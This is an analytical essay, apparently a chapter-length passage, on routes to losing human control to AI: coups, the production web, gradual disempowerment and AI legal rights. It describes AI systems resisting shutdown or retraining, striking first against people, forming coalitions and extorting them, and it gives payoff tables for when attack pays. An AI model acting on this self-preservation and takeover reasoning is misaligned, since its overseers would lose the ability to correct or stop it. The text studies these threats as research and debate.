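Those who hold the technical-difficulty view can reply more hopefully that people who knew how to align AI could build it to refuse illegal orders, as good soldiers are supposed to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. If every copy of a model shared this goal, all of them would refuse, so the uniformity that makes AI so useful to plotters would work against them.

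A plotter could get round this in several ways. Some orders in a coup may be legal individually, especially if AI has already searched the law for gaps. The plotter could also deceive the model, perhaps with false reports that the other side had started a coup. Or the plotter could use a "helpful-only" model, which carries out any request and which companies often produce for testing and internal work. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* asked why such models need to exist. A reply in the discussion accepted that companies could plausibly use models that still refuse some requests, remove the refusals only for particular tests, and delete those versions afterwards. This would be an easy improvement, though it would not stop a developer who was part of the plot.

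More fundamentally, refusal conflicts with another aim of safety research. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down if its goals turn out to be wrong. But people who can correct an AI's goals can also replace them with bad ones. An AI that resisted every such change would be safe from plotters, but its makers could never fix a mistake in its values. Another reader therefore preferred AI that follows human intentions, arguing that mistaken values could be locked in for good. The first reader answered that models already learn some values when companies train them not to help with bombs, and that they would need to learn more to recognise an elaborate plot.

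As a compromise, a model could refuse to help with a coup but not resist shutdown or retraining. The plotter would then have to retrain it, so the protection would depend on who can do so. If one executive can order retraining, the refusal may last only a few days. If retraining requires approval from several people who do not answer to that executive, and outside auditors test the result, the plotter needs accomplices again.

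## Losing human influence without a rogue AI

On the structural view, people could lose control of their societies even if nobody plotted to seize it and no AI system sought it. Companies and governments would each hand a little more work to machines, usually for sensible reasons, until people no longer had much say. Andrew Critch described one version in 2021, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a broader one in 2025. Critics of both ask how AI that does what its owners want could leave those owners powerless.

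### Critch's production web

Critch, an AI researcher, tells several versions of one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that analyses a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually companies in construction, materials, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a self-sufficient "production web". Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

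At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies now pay one another in digital currencies that leave regulators no paper trail. Competition law also offers little help, because its test is whether consumers benefit, and they do. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

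Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same, and Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever people or machines carry out each step.

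Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, says these processes are better explained by roles and market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, than by what particular firms do.

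Competition keeps the production web going, because a company that refuses to automate loses customers to one that does. Critch therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system would be enough. He also wants people to reduce the competitive pressure and develop ways for companies and countries to cooperate.

The versions of the story provide less independent support than they seem to, because they all assume that the most efficient companies win quickly. One admirer of the post objected that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on slow adoption raises the same doubt. Even if replacing managers, engineers or banks would not stop the process, a public refusal to buy from the companies involved might.

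### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF, agreed with Critch that humanity would handle most dangers better if people could more easily reach deals that benefit everyone. He also agreed that AI could make such deals easier or harder. But he thought the production web would not arise if each AI system were well aligned with its own user.

Christiano asked why an AI-run company that served its shareholders would pursue production for its own sake and leave them with nothing. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where events were heading. If food became scarce, the AI would work as hard to secure it as other machines worked to secure electricity.

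Critch answered with a story about the board. At first the AI chief executive consults the directors regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so they tell it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps directors satisfied while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment, the kind of failure that alignment research exists to prevent.

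Christiano's objection is convincing about the story's ending, since an AI that knowingly lets its owners die is hardly serving them. Critch's answer is more convincing about the beginning, because owners who fear their rivals may tell an AI to stop asking for instructions, and the AI can faithfully obey.

They also disagreed about how much ground a company would lose to competitors by looking after people. Christiano gave an example in which the average actor reinvests 99% of its income and another reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the second actor's share of the economy falls by about a third by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. (Christiano's rough figure was a half.) People could therefore live well with very little competitive disadvantage.

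Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He worried about an earlier period, in which organisations that wanted only growth might outgrow the rest before anyone regulated them, and others might copy them to keep up. Christiano asked why they would outgrow the rest, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. Critch did not describe a mechanism concrete enough to settle this.

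### Is coordination among AI systems a new problem?

Christiano thinks reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people, so research on today's treaties, companies and governments would generally be more useful than research on how AI agents interact. Critch thinks coordination between AI systems is different enough to need its own technical work. For example, software might let two parties inspect each other's commitments, so that each could safely cooperate.

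One of Critch's reasons is that simple goals may be easier to coordinate around than complicated ones. Two societies may struggle to agree about how people should live, while the parts of each society that manage production readily agree to produce more. These parts might then cooperate so well that they overwhelm both societies. Christiano replied with the example of widget factories in America and China. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would not favour an alliance of widget makers against everyone else.

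Christiano makes the stronger argument in this exchange, because Critch needed an example of producers cooperating across borders against their own societies' interests and did not give a convincing one. But Critch's case for research on verification does not depend on such cooperation, since rivals who would both prefer to slow down, whether human governments or AI systems, need a way to check on each other.

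Critch and Christiano were closer than their examples suggest. Critch said the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it required being good at both. He wanted new researchers to work on cooperation because he expected technology companies to pay for alignment anyway, but he did not want Christiano to leave alignment research.

Carl Shulman argued that governments could stop the production web. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for about two-fifths of the world economy, and their leaders had already regulated companies and fought wars over much smaller threats. If their AI advisers were honest, those leaders would learn that unrestrained competition was about to kill them. Shulman thought they would probably avoid that outcome, as they have avoided nuclear war. This is a serious objection to a story in which everyone sees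 extinction coming, but it is weaker if people lose influence but stay alive and comfortable.

Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more societies racing to extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single AI. In 2024 he put a 50% chance on humanity gradually giving up control to AI in a way that led to extinction. These are personal judgements, and the production web shows more about how he thinks this could happen than about how likely it is.

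### Krueger on safety as a common good

David Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* helps explain why a board might accept less oversight than its members would like. Safety is expensive, and when it means preventing human extinction, everybody benefits whether or not they paid for it. Krueger calls this a common good, though economists usually say "public good". A developer pays the full cost of making its system safer but receives only a tiny part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to pay.

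Krueger imagines a system that would earn its maker a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Many people would accept that risk to their own life for that much money, but the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is about 8,000. Krueger says he would not want to make the trade but expects that others would if such systems existed.

Partial success at alignment could strengthen the temptation to deploy AI. Nobody gains much by deploying AI that ignores instructions. As alignment improves, AI becomes useful enough to be very profitable while its developers still cannot tell whether it is trustworthy. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". His argument supports more alignment research if that research can get developers past this stage before they deploy AI widely, but it supports restraint if they would deploy as soon as they reached it.

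Human approval may become one of the safety measures that delay organisations most, because people might take weeks to discuss a result that an AI system could act on in milliseconds. This makes Critch's scenario of an impatient board easier to believe, although, as Christiano would point out, the AI that the board members deploy in it is still imperfectly aligned.

Krueger's other argument applies even to well-aligned AI. He imagines everyone waking up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, which resembles having AI that serves its users. Existing laws work partly because most people do not find and exploit every loophole, and there might be no time to write better ones. If only one person became that much smarter, which resembles AI that serves only its developer, power would become extremely concentrated.

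### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

Krueger also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of gradual change. It argues that large social systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

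People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has earned wages too. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income, and markets start to follow the preferences of whoever has the money.

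Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy AI for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. They must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they employ people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. If workers expect a skill to become worthless, fewer will learn it, which makes companies more dependent on AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Good wages in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that automation was harmless.

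Culture has depended on people to pass on ideas and customs. Those that badly damage the communities that hold them tend to disappear along with those communities, which has set a rough limit on how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems write most of what people read and increasingly communicate with one another, harmful ideas could spread without depending on healthy human communities.

Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included this material. Some models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through human culture. It falls far short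 of showing that culture could continue without people.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. AI would weaken these checks on government even if nobody planned to seize power, because ministries could automate for efficiency and armies could automate to keep up with rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments can often ignore their citizens because they do not need to tax them.

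These systems may not correct one another. Voters could demand regulation, and the state could make companies share their profits, but companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the public comes to see AI as better at making decisions, politicians will find it easier to automate government and harder to protect human jobs.

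A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes automated companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the government regulates AI-generated culture to protect its citizens, it gains more power over what they see and believe.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy but have little influence, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and leave them unable to meet basic needs. They think that either loss of influence could become permanent, and that the severe one could lead to extinction.

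### A state that stops relying on wages

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and 20 from companies. Automation then reduces wage taxes to 20 and raises company taxes to 130.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 80 | 20 |
| Tax from companies | 20 | 130 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 150 |
| Extra tax from spending 10 on schools and clinics | 15 | 3.75 |
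| Tax lost if all workers strike for a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The example assumes that healthier and better-educated workers earn about 19% more. Before automation, spending 10 on health and education brings in 15, so even a selfish government would do it. After automation, the same spending brings in less than 4. A general strike also puts much less financial pressure on the government. Before automation, it stops the companies too and costs the government a twelfth of its annual revenue. After automation, the companies keep running and the government loses only about 1%.

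This government has 50% more money and could treat its citizens better than before, but it has lost a financial reason to do so, and its citizens have lost one way to force it to. Elections would still give it a reason, so the example does not show that the government would abandon its citizens. Norway already had strong institutions when it discovered oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy. The comparison with oil states is therefore more worrying for countries whose institutions are already weak, or where automation has already undermined elections.

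### Would voters and owners keep control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people could lose their wages and still keep their wealth, because they would own the machines that earned the income. Even if AI systems received wages, companies could create so many copies that competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI income heavily and give the proceeds to people. Davidson expects the shift to AI labour to concentrate wealth and power among a small group of people, but doubts that it would disempower humanity as a whole.

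People with money could also keep some control over culture because they would be its main consumers. Davidson argues that people exploited by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who flourished. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also gains influence over demand. He points to foreign social media accounts that have almost no money but influence what Elon Musk thinks.

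On ownership, Kulveit replied that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. An owner may also receive income without having any say over the business. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the king's name even though the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it.

The royal example is weaker than it looks because, as another participant pointed out, English kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the kings who followed had those precedents to consider. The example does support Kulveit's narrower point that a legal title can outlast the power it once carried.

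A colleague answering for Kulveit noted that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so owning stocks in general might not give them part of the largest gains. The colleague added that someone who loses their savings may recover if they can work, but someone who lives entirely on investments may not. Ownership would therefore protect people less once they had no work to fall back on.

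### Would aligned AI advisers warn people?

Davidson's strongest argument is about the few dozen leaders who control the most powerful countries and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders could have truthful, superintelligent advisers who would warn them that they were about to lose control. They would also have strong reasons to cooperate, and dealing with one another repeatedly would make cooperation easier. Davidson finds it hard to see how they would end up powerless.

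Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that governments and companies would have AI advisers too, probably more numerous and far more capable than an ordinary citizen's. A citizen's adviser might be loyal and still lose every argument with the government's. It might also refuse to help. One defender imagines an adviser that agrees the government needs drastic reform but says it cannot legally help, and offers mental health advice instead.

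A warning may also fail to change what people do. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. If enough leaders did so, others would have to compete with them in the meantime. Even those who wanted to cooperate might disagree about how to divide the benefits.

Davidson also wrote the best case against his own position. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users because people prefer it, and then deny, even to themselves, that it is less truthful. Governments might want AI that justifies their policies. The minority who still wanted honest advice could get it, but others would treat their warnings as attacks. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected. He still thought this outcome unlikely, because companies have strong reasons to use truthful AI internally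 and AI would have to be accurate wherever people could check its answers.

These replies are more convincing about the public than about heads of state. A citizen whose honest adviser warns that a policy is harmful still has only one vote, whereas a president given the same warning can change the policy. Showing that everyone would lose influence requires explaining why the few people with the most power would fail to use it. The wish to get ahead of a rival is a plausible reason, but Christiano and Shulman doubted that this kind of bargaining failure would continue in the face of extinction.

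### Does the scenario need misalignment after all?

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave power with a few humans. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI is aligned, but that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well, he thinks everyone could still lose influence. If it means AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the scenario fails. Most companies are working towards something close to the first meaning.

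Kulveit argues that the risk from government AI depends on whom it serves. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers could end up approving decisions they no longer really make. If it serves one person, such as the president, it would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not see the first problem coming and change the AI's goals. They might, but they would need to understand the system well enough, and have enough authority, to overrule an institution that relied on it.

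Another possibility is AI that does not seek power but is still somewhat misaligned, perhaps honest about results people can check but misleading about long-term effects. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed would either improve it quickly or prove too misaligned to help. But he allows that partial misalignment might persist if alignment becomes harder as AI grows more capable and its work more complicated.

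Davidson's criticism succeeds against the claim that economic pressure alone would disempower every human. It is much less reassuring for most people, because he accepts that they could lose influence while a small elite kept it. A worker with no economic leverage and no effective vote would gain little from some humans still being in charge. The critics and defenders therefore disagree mostly about who would be left with power and which research would help.

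Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI might be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could make better decisions on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people need some way to change course if the decisions stop serving them. A patient may reasonably let a surgeon make most of the decisions in an operation, but would not give up the right to choose another surgeon.

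### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like the takeover in *AI 2027*. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

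Kasirzadeh's scenario overlaps with gradual disempowerment but leads to collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that might keep getting richer as people lose their say in it. Someone watching only for disasters could miss this loss of influence. If society does collapse, people may blame the final event too much, because a cyberattack that a healthy society could survive might destroy one already weakened by years of smaller failures.

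The distinction also affects where safeguards should go. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that an accumulative loss of control need not come from a single AI system or event. Much of the protection would therefore have to come after developers release the technology, through decisions about how society uses AI and how people meet their needs if they lose their jobs. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, likewise treats harmful feedback loops as one kind of structural risk.

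Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice changes in their lives, argue about what those changes mean, and organise against them. They may also react to what they expect AI to do, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that the expectation of very advanced AI might cause before the AI exists.

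This is a good criticism of any forecast that people will drift passively into powerlessness. Resistance could preserve human control, although a serious conflict over AI could also do great damage. In the illustrative budget, a strike has far more effect before automation than after it, so people might have the most leverage while the danger still seems remote. Davidson hopes society can respond to gradual problems as they appear, but this works only if people act before they lose the means to do so.

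### What would show that it was happening?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing important decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or reform the institution that uses it. The loss of influence becomes permanent only if no realistic way to restore it remains. The number of tasks AI performs would therefore be a poor measure of whether people could take them back.

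Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence. In the economy, researchers could track labour's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they could track what share of widely read or watched material is made by people. In politics, they could examine how complicated laws have become, how much courts and ministries rely on AI, and whether elections still change policy.

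No single measure would be enough to confirm Kulveit's prediction of general disempowerment. A long, steep fall in labour's share of American output would be striking, because that share has stayed near 60% for more than a century. But if the money went to human shareholders who still controlled their companies, the fall would better support Davidson's prediction of concentrated power. The evidence for Kulveit would be stronger if owners, ministers and voters all found it harder to reverse decisions they disliked at the same time, and if a loss of influence in one part of society regularly led to losses in others.

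Evidence for Kasirzadeh's scenario, by contrast, would be moderate failures that become more common, affect more systems at once and take longer to repair. If societies recovered faster after each failure, or restored human control and kept it despite the cost, that would count against both accounts.

A practical test would be to switch an AI system off for a week and see whether the organisation could still do its work. A benefits office that relies on AI might pay every claim correctly but be unable to pay anyone once the system is off. Its managers would then have little real power to reject the system's decisions, even if they were legally in charge.

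## The proposal to restrain AI through law and trade

The production web illustrates how people could lose their influence through lawful trade. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, one of the philosophers who wrote *AI Survival Stories*, nevertheless think trade could protect people from misaligned AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. Companies already have these rights, even though they aren't human and their interests often differ from those of the people they deal with. The rights are meant to give a misaligned AI more to gain from peace than from attacking people, so the argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious or deserves anything.

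The proposal applies to AI of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, which is roughly human level with wide margins on both sides. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control if it tries, but it could also lose badly.

### Why neither side could trust the other

Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company if the AI resisted. Shutdown or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to act first. It also has a reason to disable people permanently, because they could regroup after a limited attack.

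Salib and Goldstein use "attack" for any attempt to stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so an ordinary shutdown counts. Each side can either attack or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as is the case of the two companies that both race when they would rather both pause.

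The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters because it reflects the assumptions that striking first is a large advantage and that an AI loses heavily when people correct it. An AI that did not mind retraining would have no reason to play this game, so successful work on corrigibility would remove the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

Salib and Goldstein reject simpler remedies. They argue that threatening the AI with penalties adds no deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down. A treaty in which both sides promise not to attack is unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to bring a case.

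The third remedy is a right not to be deleted. Suppose people can still make the AI work for them, but this right gives the AI a payoff of 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right works, because the AI needs at least 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that reduces their payoff, and the AI would know this.

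### How small contracts could change the incentives

Courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes, and sue if the buyer refused to provide it. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. They can trade repeatedly, but a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

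War remains a possible outcome. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking (a payoff of 1,000) than by trading (0). Each side therefore needs some confidence in the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that peace is the natural choice because its payoffs are so much higher, and that people could signal their intentions by granting AI rights before it is dangerous.

The more future trade a side expects, the less sure it needs to be that the other side will trade too. With these payoffs, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure when future trade is worth 5,001, 50% sure when it is worth 6,000, and about 17% sure when it is worth 10,000. Peace therefore becomes possible at 1,667 trades but remains fragile until both sides expect many more.

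Impatience is a bigger problem than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave it out of the calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, less than the 5,000 from attacking. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might be that impatient.

The proposal's evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human societies. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. An older review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These results make the mechanism plausible, but the people studied were of similar ability and none could copy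 themselves.

### What would people have to sell?

People can trade with AI only if they have something useful to offer it. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI becomes better than them at every task. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty instead, who takes an hour and charges $300. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, although Alice is faster at them.

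An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling robots to do the job would use chips it needed for something more valuable. People do not need those chips to live, but they do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take theirs and maintain its own servers. Salib and Goldstein accept that the scheme also fails if an AI can defeat people while losing almost nothing.

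### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). He thinks it matters less whether robots share human values than whether both sides accept the same way of settling disputes. If robots mainly get what they want through agreed exchanges, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". He compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

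Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, a short notice of Hanson's post, quotes the condition that makes this safe, which is that the robots must "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people. A robot that robbed people would then weaken the law that protects it from other robots.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, drew on an early version of Salib and Goldstein's article. He argues that an AI with no legal way to pursue its goals has to hide them from anyone who could shut it down, but that an AI with legal rights could state them openly and negotiate. He does not want to abandon monitoring and other controls, but thinks people worried about AI safety underrate legal rights.

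Barnett sees AI risk mainly as a problem of poor institutions. He expects AI to manage most of the world eventually, and he would rather prepare laws for that than merely delay it. By good institutions he means predictable laws, legal structures that can adapt without collapsing, and incentives that reward trade. He thinks coups result more from the failure of such institutions than from the values of the people or machines involved. He also expects future conflicts to be between mixed groups of AIs and people, because sides can form in many ways and he sees no particular reason for all humans to be on one side and all machines on the other.

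A critic asked Barnett to imagine an AI that escapes from OpenAI and joins forces with North Korea. The critic considered this a technical failure, because OpenAI would have prevented it if it could align or control its AI. Barnett answered that the AI would be aligned with North Korea, and that wars between parties with different values are better explained by a breakdown of the institutions that keep the peace. The critic's description is more useful in this case, because securing one company's AI is probably easier than ending the hostility between North Korea and its enemies.

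Their estimates were closer than they appear in this exchange. The critic gave a 10% to 20% chance that the AIs inside a company will be seriously misaligned, scheming and largely united before AI makes human workers obsolete. Barnett's estimate for the same combination ran from 3% to 20%, depending on how strictly one reads the terms. But the critic thought this combination could account for about half the misalignment risk in that period, which is a good reason to prepare for it even if mixed alliances are more likely.

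### What if the AIs join forces?

Yudkowsky has argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate and leave humanity out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, supported this view with the history of colonialism. European states fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world among themselves. Someone in the Americas who expected to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans would have been disastrously wrong.

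Hanson doubted that AIs would naturally form a coalition against people. He noted that humans outcompeted horses, but horses had not built humans or raised each one to serve a particular horse. Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island that Europeans cannot invade. The islanders hire Europeans as craftsmen and servants but forbid their own people to learn European science, which represents people's inability to keep up with AI. Three centuries later, the Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run the economy. Kokotajlo found it implausible that the islanders would still be in charge just because the Europeans had started as employees.

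Colonial history does not quite refute Hanson, because his condition was not met. The colonial powers rarely gave the people they conquered the legal protection they gave one another. But this history does show that the stronger parties can choose whom their law protects. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AIs can join forces quickly, but nearly all the agents involved were copies of one model. It is therefore better evidence of unity among copies than of an alliance between rival companies' systems.

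Salib and Goldstein's model already treats all AIs as a single player, so it can still hold if they act together. Hanson's argument is more vulnerable to such cooperation because it relies on AIs needing protection from one another. Both arguments depend on how much cooperation would raise the AIs' chance of winning.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to an AI, losing is worth 0 and continued trade is worth 60. An attack with a 70% chance of success has an expected value of 70, so the AI attacks. With a 50% chance, the expected value is 50, so the AI trades. Attacking is the AI's better option when its chance of winning exceeds 60%. The table shows how different arrangements would move that threshold.

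| Illustrative case | Value of winning | Value of peace | Attack pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights, and the AI expects shutdown | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Secure rights to trade | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Rights that people have a 30% chance of revoking, leaving the AI with nothing | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Secure rights and more profitable trade | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Secure rights, and people can destroy a fifth of what the AI would seize | 80 | 60 | 75% |

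The law can therefore make a large difference, mostly by giving the AI something to lose and making the promise believable. The last row corresponds to a system Salib and Goldstein suggest, which would cripple advanced chip production if AI attacked. Losing those chips would hurt AI much more than people.

AIs could raise their chance of winning by cooperating. Suppose victory is worth 100, and ten AIs each have a 5% chance of winning alone but a 70% chance together. With secure rights, none would attack alone, but a joint attack would be worth 70 to the group, compared with 60 from trade. They would still have to trust one another to divide the winnings. A ban on AI-owned weapons could help by lowering their joint chance below 60%. A generous reward for any AI that exposed the plot could also help. But if their joint chance reached 95%, trade would have to be worth more than 95 to them.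 No contract law can create that much value if people have little to offer, so people would have to give up almost everything they owned.

### Peace on worse and worse terms

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and an AI destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer a settlement that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% from war and people would expect 8%. Both sides would still prefer a settlement, but it could leave people with as little as 8%.

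Barnett cited the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents fight only when bargaining fails. Steven Byrnes objected that the bargain may be extortion. AIs could demand payment for not releasing a pandemic, then demand more. As they grew stronger, their final offer might be a painless death for anyone who did not resist.

Byrnes also thinks that some AIs will want to break the law wherever its limits are set. An AI that wants paperclips can make more if it owns property, and perhaps even more if it also secretly starts a pandemic that kills its human competitors. Barnett replied that crime would be a poor strategy for an AI of roughly human ability, because it could no longer make paperclips if it were caught. He thinks the law can be designed so that most misaligned AIs have no strong reason to harm people.

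Byrnes and Barnett disagree about why law works among humans. Byrnes thinks it depends on nearly everyone wanting to fit in. He argues that if 99% of people were sociopaths, the police, judges and soldiers would mostly be sociopaths too. Barnett thinks that norms such as respect for property spread because they were useful, and that AIs would adopt them for the same reason. Another commenter pointed out that companies and states are fairly ruthless but still mostly cooperate. Byrnes replied that they also lobby for favourable rules, pollute and start wars, and that the humans who run them at least need breathable air.

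Barnett gives two main reasons why AI might not harm people in the long term. First, he expects people to become less of an obstacle to AI as they lose power. This argument is weak, because people could still occupy land and use energy that AI wanted. Second, he argues that AIs may protect weaker agents because newer models will one day overtake them too. That would give even strong AIs a reason to support the law, provided they expected their successors to follow the same rule.

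Barnett admits that people may not get everything they want, but he would consider a comfortable retirement good enough. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he also questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. Someone without that doubt could accept his account of the incentives and still reject the outcome.

### Could people still switch the AI off?

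Rights could make matters worse if an AI used its earnings to become powerful enough to win. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence and on improving itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have done any harm yet. Salib and Goldstein would also refuse AI any general right to privacy or to copy itself, because millions of cooperating copies could upset the balance.

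Enforcing these duties would require much of the monitoring that safety researchers already want. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wants companies to pay their AIs and also guard against theft by them, as banks do with their staff. Barnett objected that payment means little to an AI that its owner can shut down as soon as it admits its real goals. Shlegeris agreed that legal backing would help, but pointed out that governments sometimes seize property, especially from unpopular owners, and a misaligned AI would be extremely unpopular.

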